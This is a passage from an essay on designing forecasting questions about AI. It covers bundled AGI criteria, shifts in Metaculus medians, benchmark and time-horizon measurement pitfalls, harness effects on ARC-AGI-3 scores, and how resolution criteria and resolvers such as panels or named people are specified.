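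The general-knowledge criterion is itself a bundle of tests, because a model must clear 75% in every subject. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57% of the benchmark's virology questions that it examined. A model that knew virology perfectly could lose marks for disagreeing with a wrong answer key, so a system that could do everything the question's author had in mind might fail the whole criterion on virology alone.

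The robotics criterion is probably the furthest from being met. The humanoid running Gemini Robotics 2 usually failed to screw in a light bulb, and a model car has many small parts that have to fit together. The criterion also requires robot control, which many definitions of AGI leave out. A system that could do all office work but could not control a robot would not resolve the question.

### The arithmetic of a bundle

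Suppose AI has a 90% chance of passing each of four tests by a certain date, and the results are independent. The chance of passing all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. The question may also require that a single system pass all the tests and that someone demonstrate or announce the result. If each of these requirements multiplies the chance by another 0.9, it falls to about 53%.

Four independent, equally likely tests have a 50% chance of all being passed only when each has a chance of about 84%. The median date for a bundle therefore comes when a typical test in it is already very likely to have been passed.

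A single hard test lowers the bundle's probability even more. If one test has a 30% chance of being passed, the bundle's chance cannot exceed 30%. If the bundle also includes three tests at 90% each, and all four are independent, its chance falls to about 22%. A reader who sees only the 22% can't tell whether forecasters doubt AI in general or doubt that anyone will test a system on an old video game.

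Better models tend to improve on all the tests, so the results are correlated. This correlation can raise the chance of passing every test, but not above the chance of passing the least likely one. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each of four tests, its chance of passing all four is between 60% (if no two failures ever coincide) and 90% (if the failures always coincide).

Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI progress is fast and a 20% chance that it is slow. Each of the four tests has a 98% chance of being passed if progress is fast and a 58% chance if it is slow, which makes 90% overall. The chance of passing all four is then 76%, compared with 66% if the tests were independent, because failures cluster when progress is slow.

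However, meeting some of the weak question's conditions makes others harder to meet. Training on more text makes a model better at conversation and Winograd schemas, but also more likely to have seen ten SAT exams. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it more suitable for release, but easier to identify as a machine in a Turing test. Multiplying the separate probabilities for these pairs could overestimate the chance of meeting both conditions.

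### Why the median moved

In July 2023, the weak question's median was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). The median then moved later for much of a period in which AI improved quickly.

| Date of reading | Weak question: median | Months away | Strong question: median |
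|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 23 | 4 April 2030 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 21 | – |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 | 8 November 2030 |
| December 2026 | – | – | 15 April 2030 |

Metaculus's median forecast for AGI in this weak sense moved 18 months later between January 2025 and June 2026, a period of about 17 months, so the forecast date stayed roughly two years away.

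Much of this would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind about AI. A date forecast spreads probability over many years, and each month without a result rules out the earliest part, which moves the midpoint later. In July 2025, Metaculus gave a 25% chance of a result by 28 December 2025, 50% by 2 May 2027 and 75% by 9 May 2030. Interpolating between those dates puts about 34% of the probability before 20 June 2026. If that date passed without a result, a forecaster who had learned nothing else should have removed that 34% and moved the midpoint to around May 2029, which splits the remaining 66% in half.

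Metaculus's actual median in June 2026 was 23 June 2028, almost a year earlier than that. So the later date doesn't show that forecasters had become more sceptical about AI, and they may have become slightly more optimistic. The calculation treats the crowd as one person, but some users never update their forecasts. Metaculus does give more weight to recent forecasts.

The strong question's median moved 38 months later between February and October 2025, and by the same calculation, the passage of time explains at most about half of that. The passage of time also can't move a median earlier, but the strong question's median moved 34 months earlier between June and December 2026, and the weak question's moved almost ten months earlier between June and October. Forecasters must have changed their minds in those months, or different forecasters must have joined.

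### Whether one test is holding the question back

Many people who follow the weak question blame the game Montezuma's Revenge for the delay. The prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened when Metaculus's median was 18 October 2025, and one trader bet against it because of the game and the requirement for a unified system. If a neglected game were the only obstacle, general progress in AI would do little to bring the date forward, which fits the readings up to June 2026.

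Forecasters on a separate Metaculus question evidently did not expect the game to cause the delay. That question, from 2021, asks when AI will learn to play the game in under 30 minutes, and in November 2025 its median was 29 April 2026. The weak question allows 100 hours, yet its median that month was 10 November 2027. Only 62 people forecast on the game question, though, and they may have taken "learn to play" to mean less than exploring all 24 rooms.

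The Turing test is a more plausible obstacle. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of 10 May 2029 in October 2025, a year and a half later than the weak question's. This test lasts at least two hours, and all the judges and human participants must be experts in how AI fails. To pass, an AI must convince at least half the judges that it is more human than at least 20% of the human participants. This test is harder than the weak question's Loebner contest, so its date can't simply replace the contest's, but it shows how much later the date becomes when judges are well informed.

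Nobody has an obvious reason to run the tests, which is a different kind of obstacle. A commenter in *Is weakly general AI already possible* suggested that if OpenAI could already build a qualifying system, the main uncertainty was when the company would find it worthwhile. This seems right for the Turing test, which needs judges, volunteers and a model that will pose as human. It is less convincing for Montezuma's Revenge, because hobbyists already test new models on old games for fun.

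An early version of the weak question used the same tests to define "an artificial general intelligence", and some forecasters may also still be answering the title instead of the criteria. Someone who expects powerful AI by 2027 might enter 2027 without thinking about SAT exams in the training data. The published median doesn't separate such forecasts from those of people who read every condition.

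This uncertainty also affects questions that build on this one. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligence, and in October 2026 the median forecast was 28.1 months. If the Turing test or the game delays the date for weakly general AI, the gap gets shorter without superintelligence arriving any sooner.

### The case for bundling

The weak question's author had a good reason to combine the tests. Requiring one system to pass them all made generality part of what was tested. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 exceeded a human benchmark on 57 Atari games, and GPT-3 could answer questions on almost any subject, but neither could do what the other did. If a different program had been allowed to pass each test, the question would have measured the growth of a collection of specialized programs.

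Bundling also makes it harder for a company to meet the definition by training for one benchmark, and a single date attracts attention. The weak question has about 1,800 forecasters, while the separate questions on the long Turing test and on learning Montezuma's Revenge had 175 and 62, respectively, in late 2025.

A better design keeps the bundled question and also publishes each of its tests as a separate question with the same wording. The Winograd question would probably have closed in 2023, and readers could have seen whether forecasters expected the Turing test or the Atari game to come last. The separate dates would also help check the combined one, because the bundle's median should not be earlier than the latest median among its parts. If it were, some forecasters would have to be ignoring the criteria.

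Asking about each test separately would drop the requirement that a single system pass all four. A platform could address this by also asking, "What is the largest number of these four tests that any one system will have passed by 31 December 2027?" A system that passed three would then count as progress, whereas under the present question it counts the same as a system that passed none.

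## Choosing what to measure

The Winograd and SAT tests in Metaculus's question on weakly general AI looked demanding in 2020, but models had reached the required scores on both by 2023. Any measure used in a forecasting question can stop being useful in this way, and some can also change for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. Designers mostly choose from five kinds of measure.

| Quantity | How the number is produced | Recent reading | How it usually breaks |
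|---|---|---|---|
| Single benchmark (FrontierMath) | Share of a fixed set of problems answered correctly | 94%, September 2026 | Top scores bunch near the maximum |
| Combined index (Epoch Capabilities Index) | Statistical fit across many benchmarks | About 162, June 2026 | Old values shift when new data come in |
| Time horizon (METR) | Human working time for tasks that a model completes half the time | About a working week, November 2026 | Too few long tasks to fix the estimate |
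| Realistic work | People judge finished work | 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI, November 2026 | Results depend on the choice of tasks and judges |
| Economic data | Company figures and surveys | $100 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic, July 2026 | Prices and adoption move separately from ability |

### Single benchmarks

Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems have answers that a program can check. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026.

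Part of the uncertainty is ordinary sampling error. On a test of 300 problems, a model with a true success rate of 94% will usually score between 91% and 97%, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Faulty questions can make this happen sooner. If 4% of the answers in a math benchmark's key are wrong, a perfect mathematician would score about 96%, so a model at 94% would have almost no room left to improve.

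Another problem is contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data. This can raise the model's score without making it better at mathematics. Keeping the questions private helps, but people still have to fund them and run the test. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems and solutions, apart from a set held back for checking.

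A company can also raise its score without seeing any test questions, by training on thousands of similar problems. Sarma and colleagues list this optimisation pressure, contamination and saturation as the reasons benchmarks degrade. Optimisation pressure is the hardest of the three to detect, because the model has improved at that type of problem. The score is misleading only if readers take it as a sign of wider ability.

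### What a percentage point is worth

A model whose score rises from 2% to 4% solves twice as many problems, even though the change looks tiny on a chart that runs from 0% to 100%. Todd says some forecasts proved too low because forecasters treated such a rise as equal to one from 10% to 12%, when it is closer to one from 10% to 20%.

The log-odds of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

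| Rise in score | Percentage points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 40% to 94% | 54 | 3.16 |
| 94% to 97% | 3 | 0.72 |

At low scores, each step of a given size on this scale multiplies the number of right answers by roughly the same factor. Near the top, each step divides the number of wrong answers by roughly the same factor, so halving the errors from 6% to 3% counts about as much as doubling the score from 2% to 4%.

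Suppose a model family starts at 2% and gains 0.7 in log-odds every quarter. Its scores over the next six quarters would be about 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 58%. Someone watching the percentages would see little change for six months and then a sudden rise, even though progress on the log-odds scale was steady throughout.

The log-odds scale is still only a convention. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units, as the Celsius scale does. A small gain on a benchmark could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse, so we can use benchmarks to judge which of two models is better but not by how much. This is a serious problem for anyone claiming that progress is speeding up or slowing down. It matters less for a forecasting question with a threshold, because the resolver only needs to know whether the score is above or below it. The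 choice of scale can still help the designer avoid setting a threshold that is much nearer or further than it looks.

### Test conditions and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

Changing the harness can affect a score more than a new generation of models does. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports results with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work.

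| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Suppose a platform had asked before the launch, "Will GPT-6 Astra score at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3?" The answer is no with the standard harness and yes with the adapter, at any of these effort levels. At a 60% threshold, the effort level would matter too, since Astra passes with the standard harness at maximum effort and just misses at extra high.

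A spending limit would also affect the answer. The best run with the standard harness cost $26,098, and the best with the adapter cost $18,817. Standard runs at lower effort cost more because Astra needed more actions to solve each game. A $20,000 limit would therefore exclude all four standard runs in the table and none of the adapter runs.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. This shows how much the harness matters, but the title overstates this. The adapter gives Astra back its own reasoning, so the ability to solve the games was in the model, and the standard harness discarded part of it.

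Constantin's complaint about comparisons is stronger. Many outlets, including Constantin's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. When both use that harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. On the log-odds scale, mixing the harnesses roughly triples the apparent gain, from 3.0 to 9.4.

Which harness to name depends on the question's purpose. The standard harness is better for comparing models because it is the same for all of them. The adapter is better for finding out what a model can do, since a customer or an attacker would use whatever software worked best.

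Published figures can also change. Constantin reports that OpenAI revised five of its metrics after Astra's launch, so a question about a launch-day figure could have a different answer a week later.

### Combined indices

An index reduces dependence on any one test. To build the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single level of general capability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The slope is how quickly scores rise once models are capable enough to make progress on the benchmark. A model's expected score is an S-shaped function of the slope times the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from published scores and its own tests. This allows it to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

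The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since September 2024, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length before answering. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months, close to METR's own estimate of the recent trend.

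For several leading models from 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI's 90% intervals are three to five points wide. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. A lead that small doesn't establish which model is more capable.

New data can also change the scores of old models, because Epoch AI fits all the data together. Claude Fable 5 scores 161 in ProPakistani's report but 162.5 in the series Epoch AI uses to calculate its trend. Refitting could explain the difference. Either way, the answer to "Did any model reach 162 by the end of June?" depends on which figure the resolver uses.

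Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official figures at the end of the year, but lets the resolver adjust them if their meaning has changed. This is sensible, but a question about a published number could then depend on one person's judgement.

The index also has the weaknesses of its benchmarks. A company that trains heavily for popular tests will score too high, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more. A specialised model can score low even if it is excellent in its own field, so the index is a poor choice for a designer who cares about one dangerous ability.

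### How a time horizon is calculated

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon, the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, at about 50 minutes.

1. People do the tasks. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody tries a task or nobody succeeds, a researcher estimates its length.
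2. The model attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.
5. METR repeats the fit on many random resamples of the tasks and attempts. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval.

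METR (2026) gives the curve as p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For example, if h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% time horizon is about 71 minutes, and the model has about a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task. These figures are close to METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. If β were 1, the 50% time horizon would still be 12 hours, but the 80% time horizon would be three hours. A headline that gives only one time horizon therefore leaves out how reliable the model is on shorter tasks.

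### Why the estimates widen

To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs some tasks that the model mostly completes and some that it mostly fails. As models improve, fewer tasks remain that they mostly fail. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. None took more than 30 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 still ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She added that long tasks are more likely than short ones to have human times that were estimated instead of measured.

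*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how strongly a time-horizon estimate depends on long tasks. It tested Astra without letting the model write out its reasoning, which is a different measure from METR's, and estimated a time horizon of 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of two to 96 hours, and assuming Astra would fail them all, cut the estimate to about 19 minutes, even though Astra's measured performance was the same.

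Short tasks can distort the estimate too. METR recalculated the time horizon for Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. The 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though this hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one. The real model's unexpected failures on easy tasks had flattened its curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

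One could also reasonably leave out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Doing so lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of its high scores on a handful of machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop reflects the influence of a few tasks. The human times are also noisy, since METR estimates that only about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length.

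In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of models such as Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. METR had warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the new figure depends heavily on the added tasks and on how well METR estimated the time people would need for them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

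### What a time horizon does and doesn't mean

A one-week time horizon refers to tasks that take people a week, and models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

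The human times come from people new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knows the code would often be faster. The tasks are also mostly about software, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and general computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons.

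The 99% time horizon is a more demanding standard, but nobody can measure it well at present. METR (2026) explains that if 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% time horizon would be zero.

Equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that improved steadily would have seemed to improve faster as it crossed the range from two to 30 minutes.

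Despite these problems, a time horizon has a unit people understand, and METR states the uncertainty. A designer can use a time horizon effectively by choosing a threshold well inside the range the tasks cover. The 80% reading helps because it is much shorter than the 50% reading and has more tasks on both sides of it.

### Paid and realistic work

In benchmarks of realistic work, people judge a finished product. For GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work. Other professionals then compared a model's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in almost 48% of comparisons.

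The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index a month later. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video production and game development. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

Two measures of realistic work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, were published a month apart, and their results differed by a factor of nearly 20. GDPval gives the model a well-specified task and all the files it needs. The Remote Labor Index has longer projects, and many require video, 3D models or other formats that language models of that time handled badly. Both results describe models that are now more than a year old, but the gap still shows that "real work" can refer to very different tasks. Human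 judgement adds uncertainty too, because a new group of judges may be stricter than the last.

AI companies have begun to publish data from their own laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how its staff use agents, how researchers spend their time, and how many experiments they run. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference (running a trained model). Success therefore varied widely with the kind of task, even within one company.

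*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such data to challenge the time-horizon trend. Naam estimates that, for the same models at 80% reliability, benchmark-based time horizons are 33 times longer than those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those on real work at Google. The gap is probably real, but its size is doubtful because METR did not measure the benchmark-based horizons. Naam estimated them from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

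The 80% level also exaggerates the difference. If more than a fifth of real tasks fail because of missing files, vague requests or goals that nobody could meet, no model can have an 80% time horizon of any length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the analysis. The gap seems smaller at 50%. OpenAI's agents completed almost half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, while METR's time horizon is about 40 hours, which is 10 to 20 times longer. The comparison is rough because OpenAI and METR may define success differently.

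### Economic data

Economic figures measure what people do with AI. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Annualised revenue is normally a recent month's sales multiplied by 12, so for a fast-growing company it is well above what customers paid over the past year. Outsiders often depend on company statements and leaks, which may not all count sales through cloud partners in the same way.

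Revenue never saturates, and it is hard to inflate by training on test questions. But it depends on price and adoption as well as ability. If a company halved its prices and customers used 50% more, its revenue would fall by a quarter even though its models did more work. Free models that people run on their own computers add little to anyone's revenue.

Measuring the share of work done with AI avoids the problem of prices. Todd puts this share at 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. Such figures usually come from surveys, in which people must remember and classify their own use. An employee who asked AI for a better word and one who handed over a whole report might both count the task as AI-assisted. Many people also use AI built into other software without noticing it.

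Economic data lag behind what AI can do, sometimes by years. When AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks, the best model could already solve 40% of FrontierMath. Ten months later, Todd still saw no large effects on GDP or employment. Economic data are therefore good for checking claims that AI has transformed the economy, but they give poor warning of what AI could do. An unreleased dangerous model earns no revenue and doesn't appear in surveys of workers.

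### Easy to score and easy to learn

An indicator should be easy to score and closely related to what matters. These aims conflict, and the way companies train AI makes the conflict worse. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. It works best when a computer can check success quickly, which also makes an indicator easy to score. The tasks that suit a forecasting question are therefore often the ones AI learns fastest, so their scores may overstate general progress.

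*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's November update, covered in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), offers some support. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

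These results show that a gap exists, but showing that it is growing would require testing models on the same open-ended tasks at several dates. A score of zero, like a score near 100%, also hides differences between models. A model that almost produced a useful evaluation gets the same zero as one that was nowhere close. METR's researchers also judged designs for their own field, and other experts might have been more or less generous.

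The best evidence on the other side comes from mathematics. FrontierMath problems have known answers, and Todd had expected a larger gap between solving them and having new ideas. Todd now writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Anyone who dismissed FrontierMath as a test of exam technique would have been badly wrong about AI's later progress on open problems.

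But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because others can check a proof. The 2026 results show that skill at problems with short, checkable answers carried over to long, original work that was still checkable. They are weaker evidence about choosing a research direction, managing people or judging a philosophical argument. How far the chasm extends probably depends on how much of such work companies can turn into smaller tasks with reliable checks, and nobody has measured that.

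Designers can address the trade-off without settling this argument. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. A designer could score the same work both ways every six months and publish both pass rates. The automatic rate would be easy to check, and changes in the gap between the two rates would show whether the automatic rate was becoming a worse guide to useful work.

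## Writing the resolution criteria and naming who decides

After choosing what to measure, a designer has to word the question so that strangers would all answer it the same way. A single vague verb can prevent this. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of "Will Waymo expand to London?", where "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or the robotaxi company's first paying passenger, which could be months apart.

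### The drafting steps

Much of the advice below comes from Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, adapted here to questions about AI.

1. Event or quantity. Describe an action or a number, not words that somebody may or may not say. A checklist for moderators at Metaculus warns against asking when a losing candidate will "concede", because people under pressure choose vaguer words.
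2. System covered. Decide whether an unreleased model counts, and whether several models may share the work.
3. Test conditions. Fix the harness, the tools, the time limit, the budget and the number of attempts.
4. Threshold. Give the number and the rounding rule, and choose between "at least 95%" and "more than 95%".
5. Source. Name the page and say which version of it counts, since publishers revise their figures. Metaculus assumes that a question is about the true answer unless the author stresses that it is about what a particular source will report.
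6. Deadline. Use a calendar date with a time zone. If the answer is a year, explain what the last option covers. In Manifold's *AGI When?*, "2049" means 2049 or later, which traders learned only from the comments.
7. Date that counts. Choose between the day a system did something, the day someone announced it and the day someone certified it.
8. Resolver. Name who applies the criteria, and who takes over if that person or body is unavailable.
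9. Fallback. Say what happens if the source disappears or nobody runs the test. The question could switch to another source, resolve as No, or be void, so that no forecast counts.
10. Edge cases. List the near misses you can imagine and rule on each. *Best practices for question writing* warns of "spurious resolutions", meaning results that fit the wording but not its purpose.

Ordinary words can be as ambiguous as technical ones. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat for under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the two sides needed an arbiter.

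### Comparing resolvers

| Resolver | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed | A few minutes | The publisher revises the data, changes the method or stops |
| Platform staff | Minutes to hours | They can read reports but can't investigate a laboratory |
| Expert panel | Recruiting, briefing and often paying people | Members leave, disagree or never meet |
| Developer's statement | Almost nothing | The developer has an interest in the answer |
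| Named person | One message | Silence, a change of mind or death |

Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Staff therefore suit questions whose answers someone else has already worked out and published. They also have to settle odd cases. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would lose power. The market counted his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties" as losing power, which, read literally, could include being stuck in a lift for half an hour.

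A developer's statement is useful for facts that only the developer knows, such as what was in the training data, but it is a poor way to settle whether AGI has arrived. At the Astra briefing, Brockman also described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler quotes. A resolver waiting for a developer to declare AGI would have had to decide whether his remarks counted.

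Some authors now use AI models as judges. In Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts*, three leading AIs are meant to judge the outcome from a prepared prompt. This is inexpensive, and anyone can repeat it if the author fixes the prompt and the model versions in advance. But nobody today can examine the systems that will be the "three leading AIs" in 2040, and on a question about AI safety they would be judging systems like themselves.

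### Asking Nick Bostrom

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). One question asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters put the chance at 1% and AI specialists put it at 9%, though only five specialists answered.

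Using Bostrom as the resolver has advantages. He has thought about the concept for decades, he can judge systems that nobody could have described in 2022, and the organisers only need to email him. But the question then depends on someone saying particular words, which the Metaculus checklist advises against, and a philosopher might well reply that AGI exists in one sense and not in another.

The tournament also asked about 2050 and 2100. Hadshar and the institute report that the superforecasters answered 20.5% for 2050 and 74.8% for 2100. Bostrom would be 127 in 2100, so forecasters must have been thinking about what someone in his place would say, or about whether AGI would exist.

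In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much. That is lower than the chance they gave that Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. The most likely explanation is that they expected Bostrom to count a less capable AI as AGI, although different numbers of people answered the two questions and the survey offered no reward for accuracy.

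Organisers could fix much of this by sending Bostrom one sentence on a set date, asking for a yes or no, and naming a substitute in case he does not reply within a month.

### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which address who decides the outcome far more carefully than most forecasting questions do.

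Each man appoints one member of a three-person committee, and those two choose a third. If either man is unavailable and has no designee, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, appoints someone who best represents his published views. It also picks the third member if the first two can't agree.

In each trial, three judges hold two-hour text interviews with one computer and three people, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer must then pass two tests:

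- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The ranking stops a computer from winning just because generous judges call everyone human. The rules also forbid the human participants from using a computer for help, and they don't require anyone to tell the truth about their life.

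Each session has at least three trials, but the rules still don't state how many the computer must pass. If it has a 40% chance of passing each of three independent trials, it has a 78% chance of passing at least one, 35% of passing at least two and 6% of passing all three. The committee may fill in details, so Kurzweil's chances could depend heavily on a decision it makes just before the test.

The bet also depends on Long Now, and the rules name no successor to it. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* says the foundation's betting site was effectively unusable for several years and recommends winding it down. Anyone who calls for a test before the final session in 2029 must also raise the money for it.

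Two forecasting sites gave different odds on the bet in 2025. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) stood at 85% in September, and Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July. The Manifold question resolves as Yes only if Long Now announces that Kurzweil has won. Doubts about that announcement may explain some of the gap, though the two sites also have different users.

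### The OpenAI and Microsoft panel

For several years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft made large sums of money depend on whether AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies tried to define AGI. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement required systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for early investors. Although the threshold was a dollar figure, somebody would still have had to judge whether a system could earn money it had not yet earned.

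In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

An independent check made sense because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft stood to lose. But the panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. If OpenAI had waited, the experts would have had nothing to verify, however capable its models were. The announcement also did not define AGI, name the panel's members or specify a voting rule, so an outside forecaster could not have predicted the verdict with much confidence.

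These terms are no longer current. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which it pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor a panel, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. Any forecasting question that named the panel as its resolver would now need a fallback.

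### Markets without a judge

On Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money, the person who creates a market usually resolves it. A user called RemNi created about 25 markets on whether AGI would arrive before various years, then deleted the account. The markets shared a description, reproduced in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, that requires a system to be able to learn quickly and from experience. After RemNi left, traders could no longer ask the creator what "quickly" meant.

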